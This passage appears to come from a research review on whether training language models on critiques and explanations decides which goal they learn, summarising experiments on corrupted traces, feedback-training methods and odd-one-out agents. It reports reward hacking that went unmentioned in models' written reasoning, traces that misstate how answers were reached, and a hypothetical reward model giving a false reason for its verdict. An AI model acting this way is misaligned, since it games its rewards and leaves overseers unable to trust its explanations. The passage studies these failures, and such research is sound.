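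But irrelevant text doesn't help on every task. Puduppully and colleagues repeated the swap with school-style maths problems, such as counting the organs of all the animals in a salt marsh. A program generates these problems, so it can check every step of a solution. The researchers trained models the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on problems needing up to 15 operations and tested them on problems needing up to 23. They also trained some models on traces whose opening sentences they had scrambled into nonsense made of the same tokens.

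| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| All sentences scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.2% |

Swapped traces gave slightly worse results than no trace. The 81.7% is high only because short problems make up most of the average, and the model could solve most of those without any working. On long problems, it did little better than the 15% a program would score by always answering zero.

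Lightly scrambled traces were as useful as correct ones, although every trace the model then wrote failed the check. But most of each scrambled trace was still intact. Accuracy fell as the scrambled part grew, and on the longest problems it dropped to or below the level of a model with no trace. So the content mattered here, even though the model didn't need all of it. The tasks differ in many ways, so it isn't clear why irrelevant text helped so much with mazes and not at all with these problems.

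### Right answers with wrong working

A model trained only on correct explanations can still write incorrect ones while getting the answer right. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on correct traces and found that invalid traces accompanied 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations, the longest in its training data. At 23 operations the share was 31.6%, or 750 of 2,376 correct answers. About half of the invalid traces were well formed and had no arithmetic errors. These were invalid because a step used the wrong quantity, which a reader would notice only by comparing the trace with the problem. The maze models showed the same pattern. In a test on mazes harder than those in training, only 51.8% of the correct paths came with a valid trace.

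The working may still have contributed to the answers in the 31.6%. The check fails a step that uses the wrong quantity even if its value is right, so some of the 750 traces contain slips that didn't affect the answer. Another 352 were too garbled for the program to read. Puduppully and colleagues also note that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about verifying a model's goal by reading its explanations. The explanations were reliable on familiar problems but less reliable on new ones, where goal misgeneralization appears.

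Their training data also had a small version of the confounded features problem, because every question asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. Every trace therefore fit both "work out what the question needs" and "work towards the last quantity" equally well. The researchers separated the two by asking about an earlier quantity in the same problem. Among correct answers to problems with 20 operations, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. When the problems contained more irrelevant information, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the unnecessary steps led towards the quantity that the original question asked for.

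This result gives some support to both sides. Full worked solutions did not completely determine which rule the model followed, but in more than 90% of its correct answers the model did only what the new question required.

### What survives reinforcement learning

Developers often teach a model to imitate explanations and then continue with reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers in this second stage can make the model's explanations worse, though it doesn't always. Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded their maze models for correct paths. The model that had learned from correct traces on cave-like mazes went from 56.2% to 89.1% correct paths, while the validity of its traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The equivalent model for ordinary mazes also improved, and its traces stayed about 98% valid.

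Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested how much the original explanations matter once this second stage is over. They used OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, and a standard set of school maths problems. They inserted six kinds of mistakes into the solutions, all of which they had seen real models make, such as multiplying instead of dividing. Depending on the version, the trace, the final answer, or both were wrong. They also varied where the mistake occurred and what share of the examples had one, which gave 361 training sets, including one without mistakes.

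After imitation alone, average accuracy was 43.61% with clean data and 13.80% when every example contained an error, so the content of the examples evidently mattered. (An answer counted as correct if either of two attempts was right.) But these averages combine wrong traces with wrong answers, so they don't show how much of the drop came from the reasoning. Reinforcement learning then brought accuracy to about 60% regardless of what the model had imitated first, and even the worst starting point finished only 1.83 points behind clean data.

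Misra and colleagues also replaced the worked solutions with a few three-line sums, some of them nonsense like "655 + 115 = 26". Reinforcement learning after eight nonsense sums led to 69.30% accuracy, compared with 60.71% after clean worked solutions and 35.00% with no imitation stage. Eight correct sums led to only 60.93%, so the difference between correct and nonsense sums at this size is probably due to chance. The more reliable finding is that a few examples of the format raised accuracy at least as much as thousands of real explanations. Misra and colleagues conclude that models learn form from imitation and find the reasoning that works through reinforcement learning.

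If the same is true of behavior, reinforcement learning could override what a model learned from critiques. But the reward in this experiment was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it discouraged bad reasoning. When preference labels confound length with accuracy, a summarizer that aims for length gets as much reward as one that aims for accuracy, so training does not discourage the wrong aim.

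*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run at Google that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, but signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run did not test training on explanations, but it shows that training can change what a model writes without a matching change in what it does.

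### Are reasoning traces like critiques?

Proponents of critiques can reply that the experiments with corrupted traces all concern maths and puzzles, and that traces and critiques serve different purposes. A model writes a new trace as scratch work for each answer, and the trace can help just by providing room for computation. A critique comes after an output and identifies the standard that the output missed. The summarizer may not write a critique when it later writes a new summary, so anything it learned from critiques must already be in its weights.

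The experiments also gave the models another way to learn the task. A maze model trained on swapped traces still had 500,000 correct paths to learn from, and a path that reaches the goal without crossing a wall is correct regardless of the trace, so the model lost little by ignoring the traces. With confounded labels, by contrast, the critique may be the only part of the data that distinguishes accuracy from length, so a model that ignores it loses that information.

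Skeptics have a good answer to this, which is that a model can lose the information in a critique without being penalized. A summarizer that ignores the critique "the date is wrong" and aims for length will still match every preference label. The loss on the labels therefore provides no more incentive to use the critique than the maze model had to use its trace. Even if the critique contains information found nowhere else, it won't help unless some other part of training depends on what it means.

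A better reply is that the main maze models and the maths models started from random weights, so they had no prior knowledge to apply. The maze models' vocabulary of 944 symbols meant nothing to them before training. A large language model already associates "the date is wrong" with factual errors, so it can use that knowledge when it learns from a critique. Results from pretrained models are therefore more relevant, but they are mixed. Li and colleagues found that a pretrained model tolerated many wrong digits but not broken arguments, while Misra and colleagues found that errors did a lot of damage until reinforcement learning repaired it.

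The experiments make it hard to believe that models ignore the content of explanations in general. Accuracy collapsed when every digit was random, and traces stopped helping on long maths problems when they came from other problems. But neither result counts against the more moderate skeptical views that models may understand critiques without acting on them, or may act on them only in familiar settings.

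### What the view predicts for critiques

The versions imply different results for the summarizer, and swapping critiques is again a useful way to tell them apart. Suppose developers train one model on labels with the matching critiques, and another on the same labels with critiques from other pairs that describe different faults. The table shows how the two models should differ. The last two columns use the deconfounded test, where the correct summary is the short one.

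| If the model... | Effect of swapping the critiques | Matching critiques: test on news | Matching critiques: test on meeting minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignores the content | None | Prefers the long summary | Prefers the long summary |
| learns the content but doesn't use it | Changes only what the model says reviewers want | Prefers the long summary | Prefers the long summary |
| uses it only in familiar contexts | Changes the model's choices about news | Prefers the correct summary | Prefers the long summary |
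| adopts the intended goal | Changes the model's choices everywhere | Prefers the correct summary | Prefers the correct summary |

A real model could fall between these idealized cases, for instance by giving accuracy slightly more weight than it would have without critiques.

Comparing critiques only with bare labels could be misleading. In the maze experiment, traces with no relevant content raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%. A summarizer might likewise improve because critiques give it more text to train on, regardless of their content. If swapped critiques help as much as matching ones, the improvement isn't due to their meaning.

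If the skeptical view is right, the critiques a model writes may also misstate the reasons for its judgments. A generative reward model that judges by length would rate the short summary worse and then have to give a reason. Since all its training examples gave a factual error as the reason, it might well say that the short summary gets the date wrong, although the date is right. Developers could catch that by checking the article. They would have more trouble in ordinary cases, where the shorter summary does contain a mistake, because the model can reach the correct verdict by judging length.

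## How much of a critique a training update keeps

Whether a critique affects a model depends partly on how training uses it. Training changes a model's weights by reducing a loss, so every method must first convert a critique such as "the date is wrong" into something it can compute a loss from, such as a corrected summary or a new set of word probabilities. This conversion loses part of the critique. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much they compress written feedback. They range from training with the whole critique in the model's input to reducing a judgement to a single number, as preference labels do.

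Suppose a long, confident summary gives a date as 21 March instead of the article's 12 March. The reviewer writes "the date is wrong" and may add "length and tone do not matter". Training methods differ a lot in which parts of this feedback affect the model's weights.

### Imitating the corrected summary

Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) builds on the 2022 method of training a summarizer on refinements. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. An instruction-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote a first summary, and an annotator described its most important shortcoming. The model then used the post, summary and critique to write five refinements. The same model chose the refinement that best incorporated the critique, and the researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on it.

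The mathematical justification starts from an ideal summarizer, which writes summary $y$ of article $x$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(x,y)}$. Here $R$ is the summary's quality and $\beta$ sets how strongly the summarizer favours the best ones. Matching this distribution amounts to imitating samples from it, but nobody can draw such samples. ILF uses refinements as stand-ins and weights each one by its quality. As $\beta$ grows, all the weight goes to the best refinement $y^*$, which leaves

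$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big]$$

This objective trains the model to write the revised summary, which says 12 March. It includes neither the critique nor the first summary, so the reason for the change can affect the weights only through the revised text.

The refined text may still preserve much of the critique's reason. When a model learns to imitate a word it currently gives probability $p$, the gradient on that word's score is $1 - p$, so words it already expects contribute little to the update. If the refinement changes only the date, and the model gives the right date a probability of 0.3 and every other word 0.95, the gradient on the date's score is 14 times as large as on any other word's.

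But refinements don't have to be small edits, and the model learns any consistent difference between them and what it would have written. If they tend to be longer as well as more accurate, it learns to write longer summaries too. Evaluators in this study preferred the longest refinement to a random one 65% of the time, compared with 56% for the refinement that the model judged to best incorporate the critique.

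The critiques clearly influenced the refinements. The selected ones fixed the critique's main point 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% when the model rewrote the summary without seeing the critique. That still leaves more than 40% that missed the point. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, evaluators compared each model's summaries with human-written ones:

| Model | Preferred to human-written summaries |
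|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% |
| ILF, then best of 64 by a reward model | 50.8% |

The gap between the first summaries and the refinements is the fairest measure of what the critiques added, because both rows involve imitating the same instruction-tuned model. That gap is 4 points, but it could be partly chance because each figure has a standard error of 1.7.

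Preference labels did better in this comparison. Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on labels for the same posts, sampled 64 summaries from the instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. This beat one round of ILF and every other fine-tuned model, though it requires writing 64 summaries for each one the user sees. Combining the two methods worked best, which suggests that critiques and labels taught somewhat different things. (The 50.8% comes from a separate round of human evaluation.)

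ILF had a bigger effect on code. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) collected critiques of faulty Python programs, had a model repair the programs, and kept only repairs that passed the unit tests. Fine-tuning on 78 repaired programs raised the share of new problems solved on the first try from 26% to 36%. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own solutions to the same problems gave 22%.

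They also ran a version of the swap test on the repair step. Before any fine-tuning, the model repaired 13.8% of programs within ten tries when given the matching critique and 4.0% when given a critique of another program. The critique's content therefore affected the repairs, but the final model trained only on problems and working programs.

### Comparing predictions with and without the critique

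Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, keeps more information about where the mistake was. The model writes an answer without help. The same model then reads the feedback and goes back over the answer word by word, computing how likely it would now be to write each word. Training moves the predictions it made without the feedback (the "student") towards the ones it makes with the feedback (the "teacher"):

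$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \mathrm{stopgrad}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

Here $c$ is the feedback, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to word $t$, and KL measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The stopgrad operator holds the teacher's predictions fixed, so that the student moves towards the teacher and not the other way round. In effect, each possible next word gets a credit of

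$$A_t(w) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(w \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the summarizer gave "21" a probability of 60% and "12" a probability of 30%. After reading the critique "the date is wrong" and checking the article, it gives them 5% and 85%. The credit is about −2.5 for "21", +1.0 for "12", and close to zero for words the critique doesn't affect. A preference label against this summary would penalize every part of it equally, including the correct parts.

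Hübotter and colleagues observed this with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They asked it for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, then told it "Don't include n." The teacher's predictions differed from the student's mainly at the few symbols that set where the range ends.

On 131 programming contest problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) reached 41.2%, and fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers, which is close to ILF, reached 42.7%. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers and gives every word in an answer the same credit, based on how that answer's reward compares with the group's average.

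When the model had already solved a problem in another attempt, the teacher saw that solution as well as the written feedback, so these gains can't be credited to the feedback alone. With only the error messages and failed tests, accuracy reached 39.9%, slightly below what GRPO achieved with somewhat longer training. With only the solutions it reached 42.6%, and with both 48.3%. Feedback describing the mistake helped mainly when combined with a correct solution.

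SDPO also depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the teacher isn't trained to do this, so it relies on the model's existing ability. SDPO did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, but improved relative to GRPO as model size increased. For example, if a summarizer responds to "the date is wrong" by hedging every date, SDPO will teach it to hedge dates.

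Some evidence suggests that the content of the feedback drives the update. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applied SDPO to users' follow-up messages. When a user requested an email and then asked an unrelated arithmetic question, the credits were close to zero throughout the email, so the model learned very little from the irrelevant message. In the maze experiments, by contrast, a trace from the wrong maze helped as much as one from the right maze.

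Training the model towards "12" on a single article could just make it memorize the date. Over thousands of articles with different mistakes, reading dates more carefully is probably easier to learn than every individual correction, but the loss doesn't require the model to read names and totals more carefully too.

### Letting a reward decide which corrections count

Other methods use the critique to produce a refinement and then a reward to decide whether to reinforce it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, call theirs RLTF-SD. The model writes a first attempt, reads a critique and writes a second attempt $y_1$. Training then changes the probability of writing $y_1$ straight away, without the critique, in the direction

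$$\big(R(x, y_1) - \bar{R}_0\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)$$

where $\bar{R}_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts. Comparing with first attempts matters because second attempts can be too good to learn from. If each of eight second attempts has a 95% chance of being right, all eight are right 66% of the time, and comparing them with each other would give no signal.

However, a confounded reward can undo the effect of a critique. Suppose the toy reward model gives a summary one point each for being accurate, long and confident. If the first attempts are all long, confident and wrong, their average reward is 2. A refinement that fixes the date and stays long and confident gets 3, so training reinforces it. A refinement that fixes the date but is short and hedged gets 1, so training makes it less likely, even though the critique made it accurate.

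This problem didn't arise in most of Song and colleagues' experiments, because puzzles and maths problems have answers that a program can check. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with critiques from a much larger model and tested it on first attempts, with no critique available. The table includes a second method, RLTF-FM, which trains the model to predict critiques:

| Task | GRPO | GRPO over two attempts, with a critique between | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
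|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Merely showing the model critiques during training usually did little to improve its first attempts, except on Binary Matrix. The model learned to use critiques, but that skill didn't help when it had none. When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, RLTF-SD performed worse on both tasks they tried, so the detail in the critiques helped.

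*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Critique-GRPO, a training method that lets researchers compare how much a critique helps before and after the update. The model answers a maths problem several times. If every answer is wrong, it reads critiques and writes refinements. Training then treats the original answers and refinements as one group, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and reinforces those above the group's average. It also gives extra weight to words in a refinement to which the model assigns a low probability. In the summary example, these would include the corrected date.

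The researchers tried critiques with different amounts of detail on Qwen2.5-7B. The middle column below shows how many problems an already trained model could solve after reading a critique, counting only problems it had failed in all four earlier attempts. The last column gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks after training with Critique-GRPO.

| Critique | Failed problems solved after refinement | Accuracy after training |
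|---|---|---|
| None (best GRPO variant) | – | 42.7% |
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 7.1% | 44.6% |
| The same, plus the right answer | 6.9% | 45.3% |
| Step-by-step critique | 55.4% | 47.1% |

A detailed critique made the model about eight times as likely to fix a stubborn failure as a bare "incorrect" did. After training, the difference between the two kinds of feedback was 2.5 points, and the bare verdict alone accounted for nearly half of the improvement over GRPO. Most of the critique's immediate benefit did not carry over to new problems.

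The paper's breakdown of the method also shows that the way training used the refinements made more difference than having them. Adding refinements from critiques raised average accuracy by 0.6 points, choosing better refinements by another 0.7, and putting extra weight on unlikely words by 3.1. The weighting is applied to the refinements, so its effect isn't independent of the critiques.

### Predicting the critique itself

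RLTF-FM is the only method here whose loss contains the critique's own words. The model reads its own answer and learns to predict what the critic wrote about it. Song and colleagues add this to ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h -\log \pi_\theta(c_h \mid x_h, y_h)\Big]$$

$J$ is the expected reward over both attempts, $c_h$ is the critique of attempt $h$, and $\lambda$ sets how much predicting critiques counts. The summarizer would learn to write "the date is wrong" after reading its summary with "21 March". This doesn't directly train it to write better summaries, but it might do so indirectly, because both tasks use the same weights and features that help spot a wrong date could also help avoid one.

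Song and colleagues analyse this idea in a simplified setting. A model that succeeds in only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its attempts needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to get a reliable signal from reward alone, but every failed attempt still comes with a critique to predict. That would explain why RLTF-FM helped so much on puzzles that the untrained model almost never solved. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues similarly found that a model trained to predict a teacher's critiques could correct itself without the teacher (*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, 2026).

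These results are evidence that a model can use what it learns from critiques. On Knights and Knaves, first-attempt accuracy was 88.0% when the model was trained to predict critiques, and 35.2% with the same two-attempt training without the prediction loss. But the reward and the critiques both favoured correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a reward that favours length. The main experiments also don't test mismatched critiques, so some of the gain might come from having extra text to predict.

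### A remark that asks for no change

In the example with seven possible goals, "length and tone do not matter" was the most valuable remark a reviewer could write, but most of these methods would lose it. The table shows what we would expect to happen to each remark, based only on the methods' objectives.

| Method | "The date is wrong" | "Length and tone do not matter" |
|---|---|---|
| ILF | The model imitates a summary with the right date | Nothing to rewrite |
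| SDPO | The right date becomes more likely | Word probabilities barely change |
| RLTF-SD, Critique-GRPO | The model learns the corrected summary if its reward is high enough | Nothing to rewrite, and the reward may still favour length |
| RLTF-FM | The model learns to write the remark | The model learns to write the remark |

Every method except RLTF-FM learns from changes in the output, but this remark contains no request for a change. It explains how the reader should interpret other judgements, and a summary can't express that explanation.

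Refinements could avoid this problem if they varied enough. A model that doesn't treat length as important might sometimes correct the date in a short, hedged summary. Including such summaries in the fine-tuning data would break the link between accuracy and length, much as placing the coin at random did in CoinRun. ILF could use these summaries if its selection step didn't favour longer refinements, but a confounded reward would penalize them.

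### Task scores and little else

The main experiments with ILF, SDPO, Song and colleagues' methods and Critique-GRPO measure results by human ratings, unit tests passed, benchmark accuracy and scores from language-model judges. None measures reward hacking or includes a deconfounded test. Critiques can also be used to train a reward model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tracks over-optimization in that setting and reports that reward models trained only on an expert's scores were much less robust than those trained on the full written feedback.

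Some of the evaluations would expose certain kinds of reward hacking. In the SDPO experiments, training used half of the unit tests and the final evaluation used all of them, so a program that hard-coded the answers to the training tests would fail the others. The LitBench scores are less likely to expose reward hacking, because a story can score well with a language-model judge without being better. RLTF-SD raised the LitBench score from 4.20 to 8.80. On WritingBench, a broader writing test with a different judge, the same model's score rose from 5.71 to 6.71. The gain may have been smaller because the model had learned to satisfy the first judge, or because it had trained only on stories.

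Scheurer and colleagues addressed a small part of the question by measuring how far fine-tuning moved GPT-3 from its starting point. ILF moved it further than fine-tuning on human-written summaries. Earlier work on preference labels had linked larger shifts to more undesirable behaviour, but Scheurer and colleagues left open whether the same holds for critiques.

### Where else the critique applies

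A critique describes what was wrong with one output but not where else the lesson applies, so a model can apply the lesson too narrowly or too widely. For example, a model criticized for getting a date wrong might later correct a date that a novel's narrator gets wrong, even though a summary of the novel may need to keep the error.

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of this problem. It used 100 instructions that each applied only in some situations, such as answering specific Python coding questions with code and no explanation. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote prompts where it applied. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered the prompts and then revised its answers to follow the instruction, which gave pairs of better and worse answers.

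Their method, C3PO, trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. It also trains the model to keep its original answers on two other sets of prompts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{applies}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{similar but doesn't apply})$$

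SFT is ordinary imitation. For the Python instruction, a similar prompt would be a question about C++ libraries. The table shows how much more closely the model followed the instruction where it applied, and how much its behaviour changed where it didn't. A perfect method would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

| Method | Where it applies | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
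| Instruction in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| DPO on the pairs alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The two columns aren't exactly comparable, because the second counts changes in either direction. Still, the results for DPO and imitation come close to showing goal misgeneralization. Both methods trained only on prompts where the instruction applied. That data fit "leave out explanations for Python questions" and "always leave out explanations" equally well, and the results on other prompts distinguished between the two. The original sentence specified where the instruction applied, but that information was missing from the answers generated from it.

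Keeping the whole sentence in the prompt didn't solve the problem either, at least for this 2023 model, though current models probably do better. C3PO solved much of it by using GPT-4 to determine in advance where each instruction applied, then turning the results into training data. This is easier for an instruction that specifies Python than for "the date is wrong", which has no stated limits on where it applies.

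Stephan and colleagues mostly studied lessons that models apply too broadly. Applying a lesson too narrowly is just as serious a problem for reducing goal misgeneralization, but their test prompts came from the same categories as the training prompts. The Critique-GRPO results give some idea of how far lessons carry over, because training used only maths problems while the benchmarks also covered science and general knowledge. Compared with the best GRPO variant, step-by-step critiques raised average accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B by 6.6 points in maths and 0.8 points in the other subjects. On Qwen3-8B the gains were 5.2 and 1.5 points. One small maths contest accounts for much of the 6.6-point gain, so the exact ratio means little, but on both models most of the benefit was in maths, the only subject in which they had received critiques.

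## Whether explanations decide between goals that fit the same training data

Better scores after training on critiques don't show which goal a model has learned, because several goals can lead to the same score. To test whether explanations decide between those goals, an experiment has to give every model the same rewards or the same examples to imitate, vary only the explanations, and then test the models in situations where those goals lead to different choices. If the models' choices follow the explanations they trained on, the explanations must have decided between the goals.

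*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines training as ambiguous between two objectives if they have the same optimal policies in every training situation. A simple example comes from *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), where option A was the correct answer throughout training. Although every label was true, the model learned to choose answers by their position.

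To test whether explanations affect which goal a model learns, an experiment needs at least two explanations that fit the same rewards but imply different goals. Comparing models trained with and without explanations isn't enough, because extra text can help regardless of its content, as it did in the maze experiment.

### Choosing the odd one out

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, ran such an experiment in a simple video game. The agent stands in a room with four objects and chooses one by walking onto it. It earns a reward of 1 for choosing the odd one out and nothing for the others. In the confounded version, the odd one out differs from the rest in colour, shape and texture, such as a red checkered square among three green striped triangles. An agent could look for the unique colour, shape, texture or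 any combination of these and earn the same reward.

Some agents also learned to predict sentences about what they were doing. When an agent was next to an object, the sentence described that object. After the agent made a choice, the sentence explained why the choice was right or wrong, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". A program generated the sentences from templates. Each agent's sentences mentioned only one feature, which was colour for one group, shape for another and texture for a third. The remaining agents had no sentences.

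The sentences didn't affect the rewards, and the agents never received them as input. The network had separate outputs for actions and sentences, but both used the same internal layers, so errors in predicting a sentence changed layers that the agent also used to choose an object. The agent could learn what "red" meant because red objects came in many shapes and textures during training, even though the object with the unique colour always had the unique shape too.

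In the deconfounded test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape, a third a unique texture, and the last had no unique feature. The table shows how often agents chose the object with each unique feature.

| Unique feature of the object | Chosen by agents without explanations | Chosen by agents trained to explain that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
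| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Lampinen and colleagues trained only three agents per condition, but the results differed far more between conditions than between agents in the same condition. Without explanations, the agents favoured colour, which is easier for such a network to learn than shape or texture. With explanations, they usually followed whichever feature the explanations had mentioned. Explanations about colour, shape and texture had the same form but led to different choices, so in this task at least, their content mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

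The explanations also did more than rule out goals. "Uniquely red" shows that colour counts but leaves open whether shape and texture do too, so four of the seven possible goals remain, as in the summary example. An agent that considered these four equally likely, and split its choices evenly when a goal fit several objects, would choose the named feature 58% of the time. The real agents chose it 86% to 96% of the time.

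These agents had no knowledge of language before training, so they can't have settled on a goal as a person would, by inferring something from what the speaker left out. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations shape the agent's internal representations and so draw its attention to one feature. On this account, predicting colour words makes colour easy to extract from the network's shared layers, and the part of the network that chooses actions then relies on colour.

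### Could the agent have explained one feature and chosen by another?

This result bears on the skeptics' argument that a model can judge by length and still write a reason about dates. The training objective allowed an agent to choose objects by colour while predicting sentences about shape, but most of the time the agents didn't. Sharing internal layers was enough to connect the explanation to the choice.

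The connection may be weaker in a large language model. The agents had to build a representation of shape to predict words about it. A pretrained model can already recognize a wrong date, so learning to write "the date is wrong" might barely change the layers it uses to write or compare summaries.

It is also unclear whether the reasons mattered or only the repeated mention of a feature. The agents predicted both descriptions of objects, such as "this is a triangle", and reasons for rewards, and the confounded experiment didn't separate their effects. In the ordinary version of the game, where the odd one out is unique in only one feature, agents could learn the task with either kind of sentence, but they learned faster with both.

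Lampinen and colleagues ran several other checks on the ordinary game. Sentences drawn at random from other situations gave no benefit, unlike the swapped traces in the maze experiment. Agents did benefit from sentences that described something in the room but didn't respond to what they were doing, though they learned much more slowly than from sentences that did respond. This difference is encouraging for critiques, which respond to what the model has just written.

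Receiving the explanations as input didn't help either. Agents that both received and predicted them performed worse, presumably because they could copy the sentence without learning anything about the objects. Song and colleagues' language models likewise gained more from predicting critiques than from seeing them.

Another version of the game tested whether agents could learn to work out for themselves which feature earned rewards. That feature changed from one episode to the next. In each episode, the agent had three practice rounds with a wand that could change an object's colour, shape or texture, followed by a deconfounded round worth ten times as much. On the harder levels, agents trained with explanations that named the relevant feature succeeded 90.5% of the time, while agents trained without them succeeded 24.6% of the time, which is close to chance. The agents trained with explanations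 received none during the test, so they had learned how to find out which feature earned rewards.

### Learning by imitation

These agents learned from rewards, but much of a language model's training consists of imitating text. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the confounded experiment with agents trained only to imitate an expert's recorded actions and predict sentences about one feature. In the deconfounded test, these agents again consistently followed that feature, so the effect doesn't depend on learning by trial and error.

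The same study tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a related task. The prompt contained four worked examples of experiments to find out which feature mattered. The answer in these examples was always one of two features. The model then faced a new case where the answer was a feature that had never been correct in the examples. Chinchilla solved such cases only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. This shows that a language model can use explanations in its prompt, but Chinchilla's weights didn't change, so the result doesn't show what the model would learn from explanations in training.

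### Shortcuts in earlier language models

In 2022, two other studies tested whether training language models on human explanations made them rely less on misleading features. The results were more mixed than those from games. They are now mainly of historical interest because the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used datasets with known shortcuts. In one task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. In the training data, the answer is usually "follows" if the sentences share most of their words, and the word "sleeping" is a sign of a contradiction. They trained some models to give only the answer and others to give the answer and then an explanation, using human-written explanations as training examples.

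On this task, explanations generally made BART and GPT-2 models more robust when training examples were few. With more examples, explanations tended to make models rely more on shortcuts, though the larger BART model mostly avoided this. Results for T5, a third model family, were mixed. Within each family, larger models tended to benefit more.

Dataset size may have mattered because the shortcuts did not always give the right answers. With enough labels, a model sees many cases in which the shortcut fails, so explanations add less, but much of its training still goes into predicting their wording. In the odd-one-out game, by contrast, no number of rewards could have separated colour from shape.

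Ross and colleagues also ran the swap test. They trained BART-large on 1,000 examples and tested it on sentence pairs that people had edited to change the right answer. The content of the explanations had a small effect on accuracy. Matching explanations raised it by 1.8 percentage points from a baseline of 71.2%, while explanations shuffled between examples lowered it by 2.1 points.

Their other experiment used explanations closer to critiques. The questions were multiple-choice, such as where to get a dog if you don't have one. Explanations of why the right answer was right raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points from 48.3%. Explanations of why the wrong answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and shortening them to the length of the right-answer explanations didn't remove the harm. Critiques also say what is wrong, so they might do similar harm, but these explanations weren't about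 the model's own mistakes, and they discussed all four wrong answers at length, with details such as a rug being a floor covering. Ross and colleagues suggest that the wrong-answer explanations may have lowered accuracy because they had little to do with the right answer.

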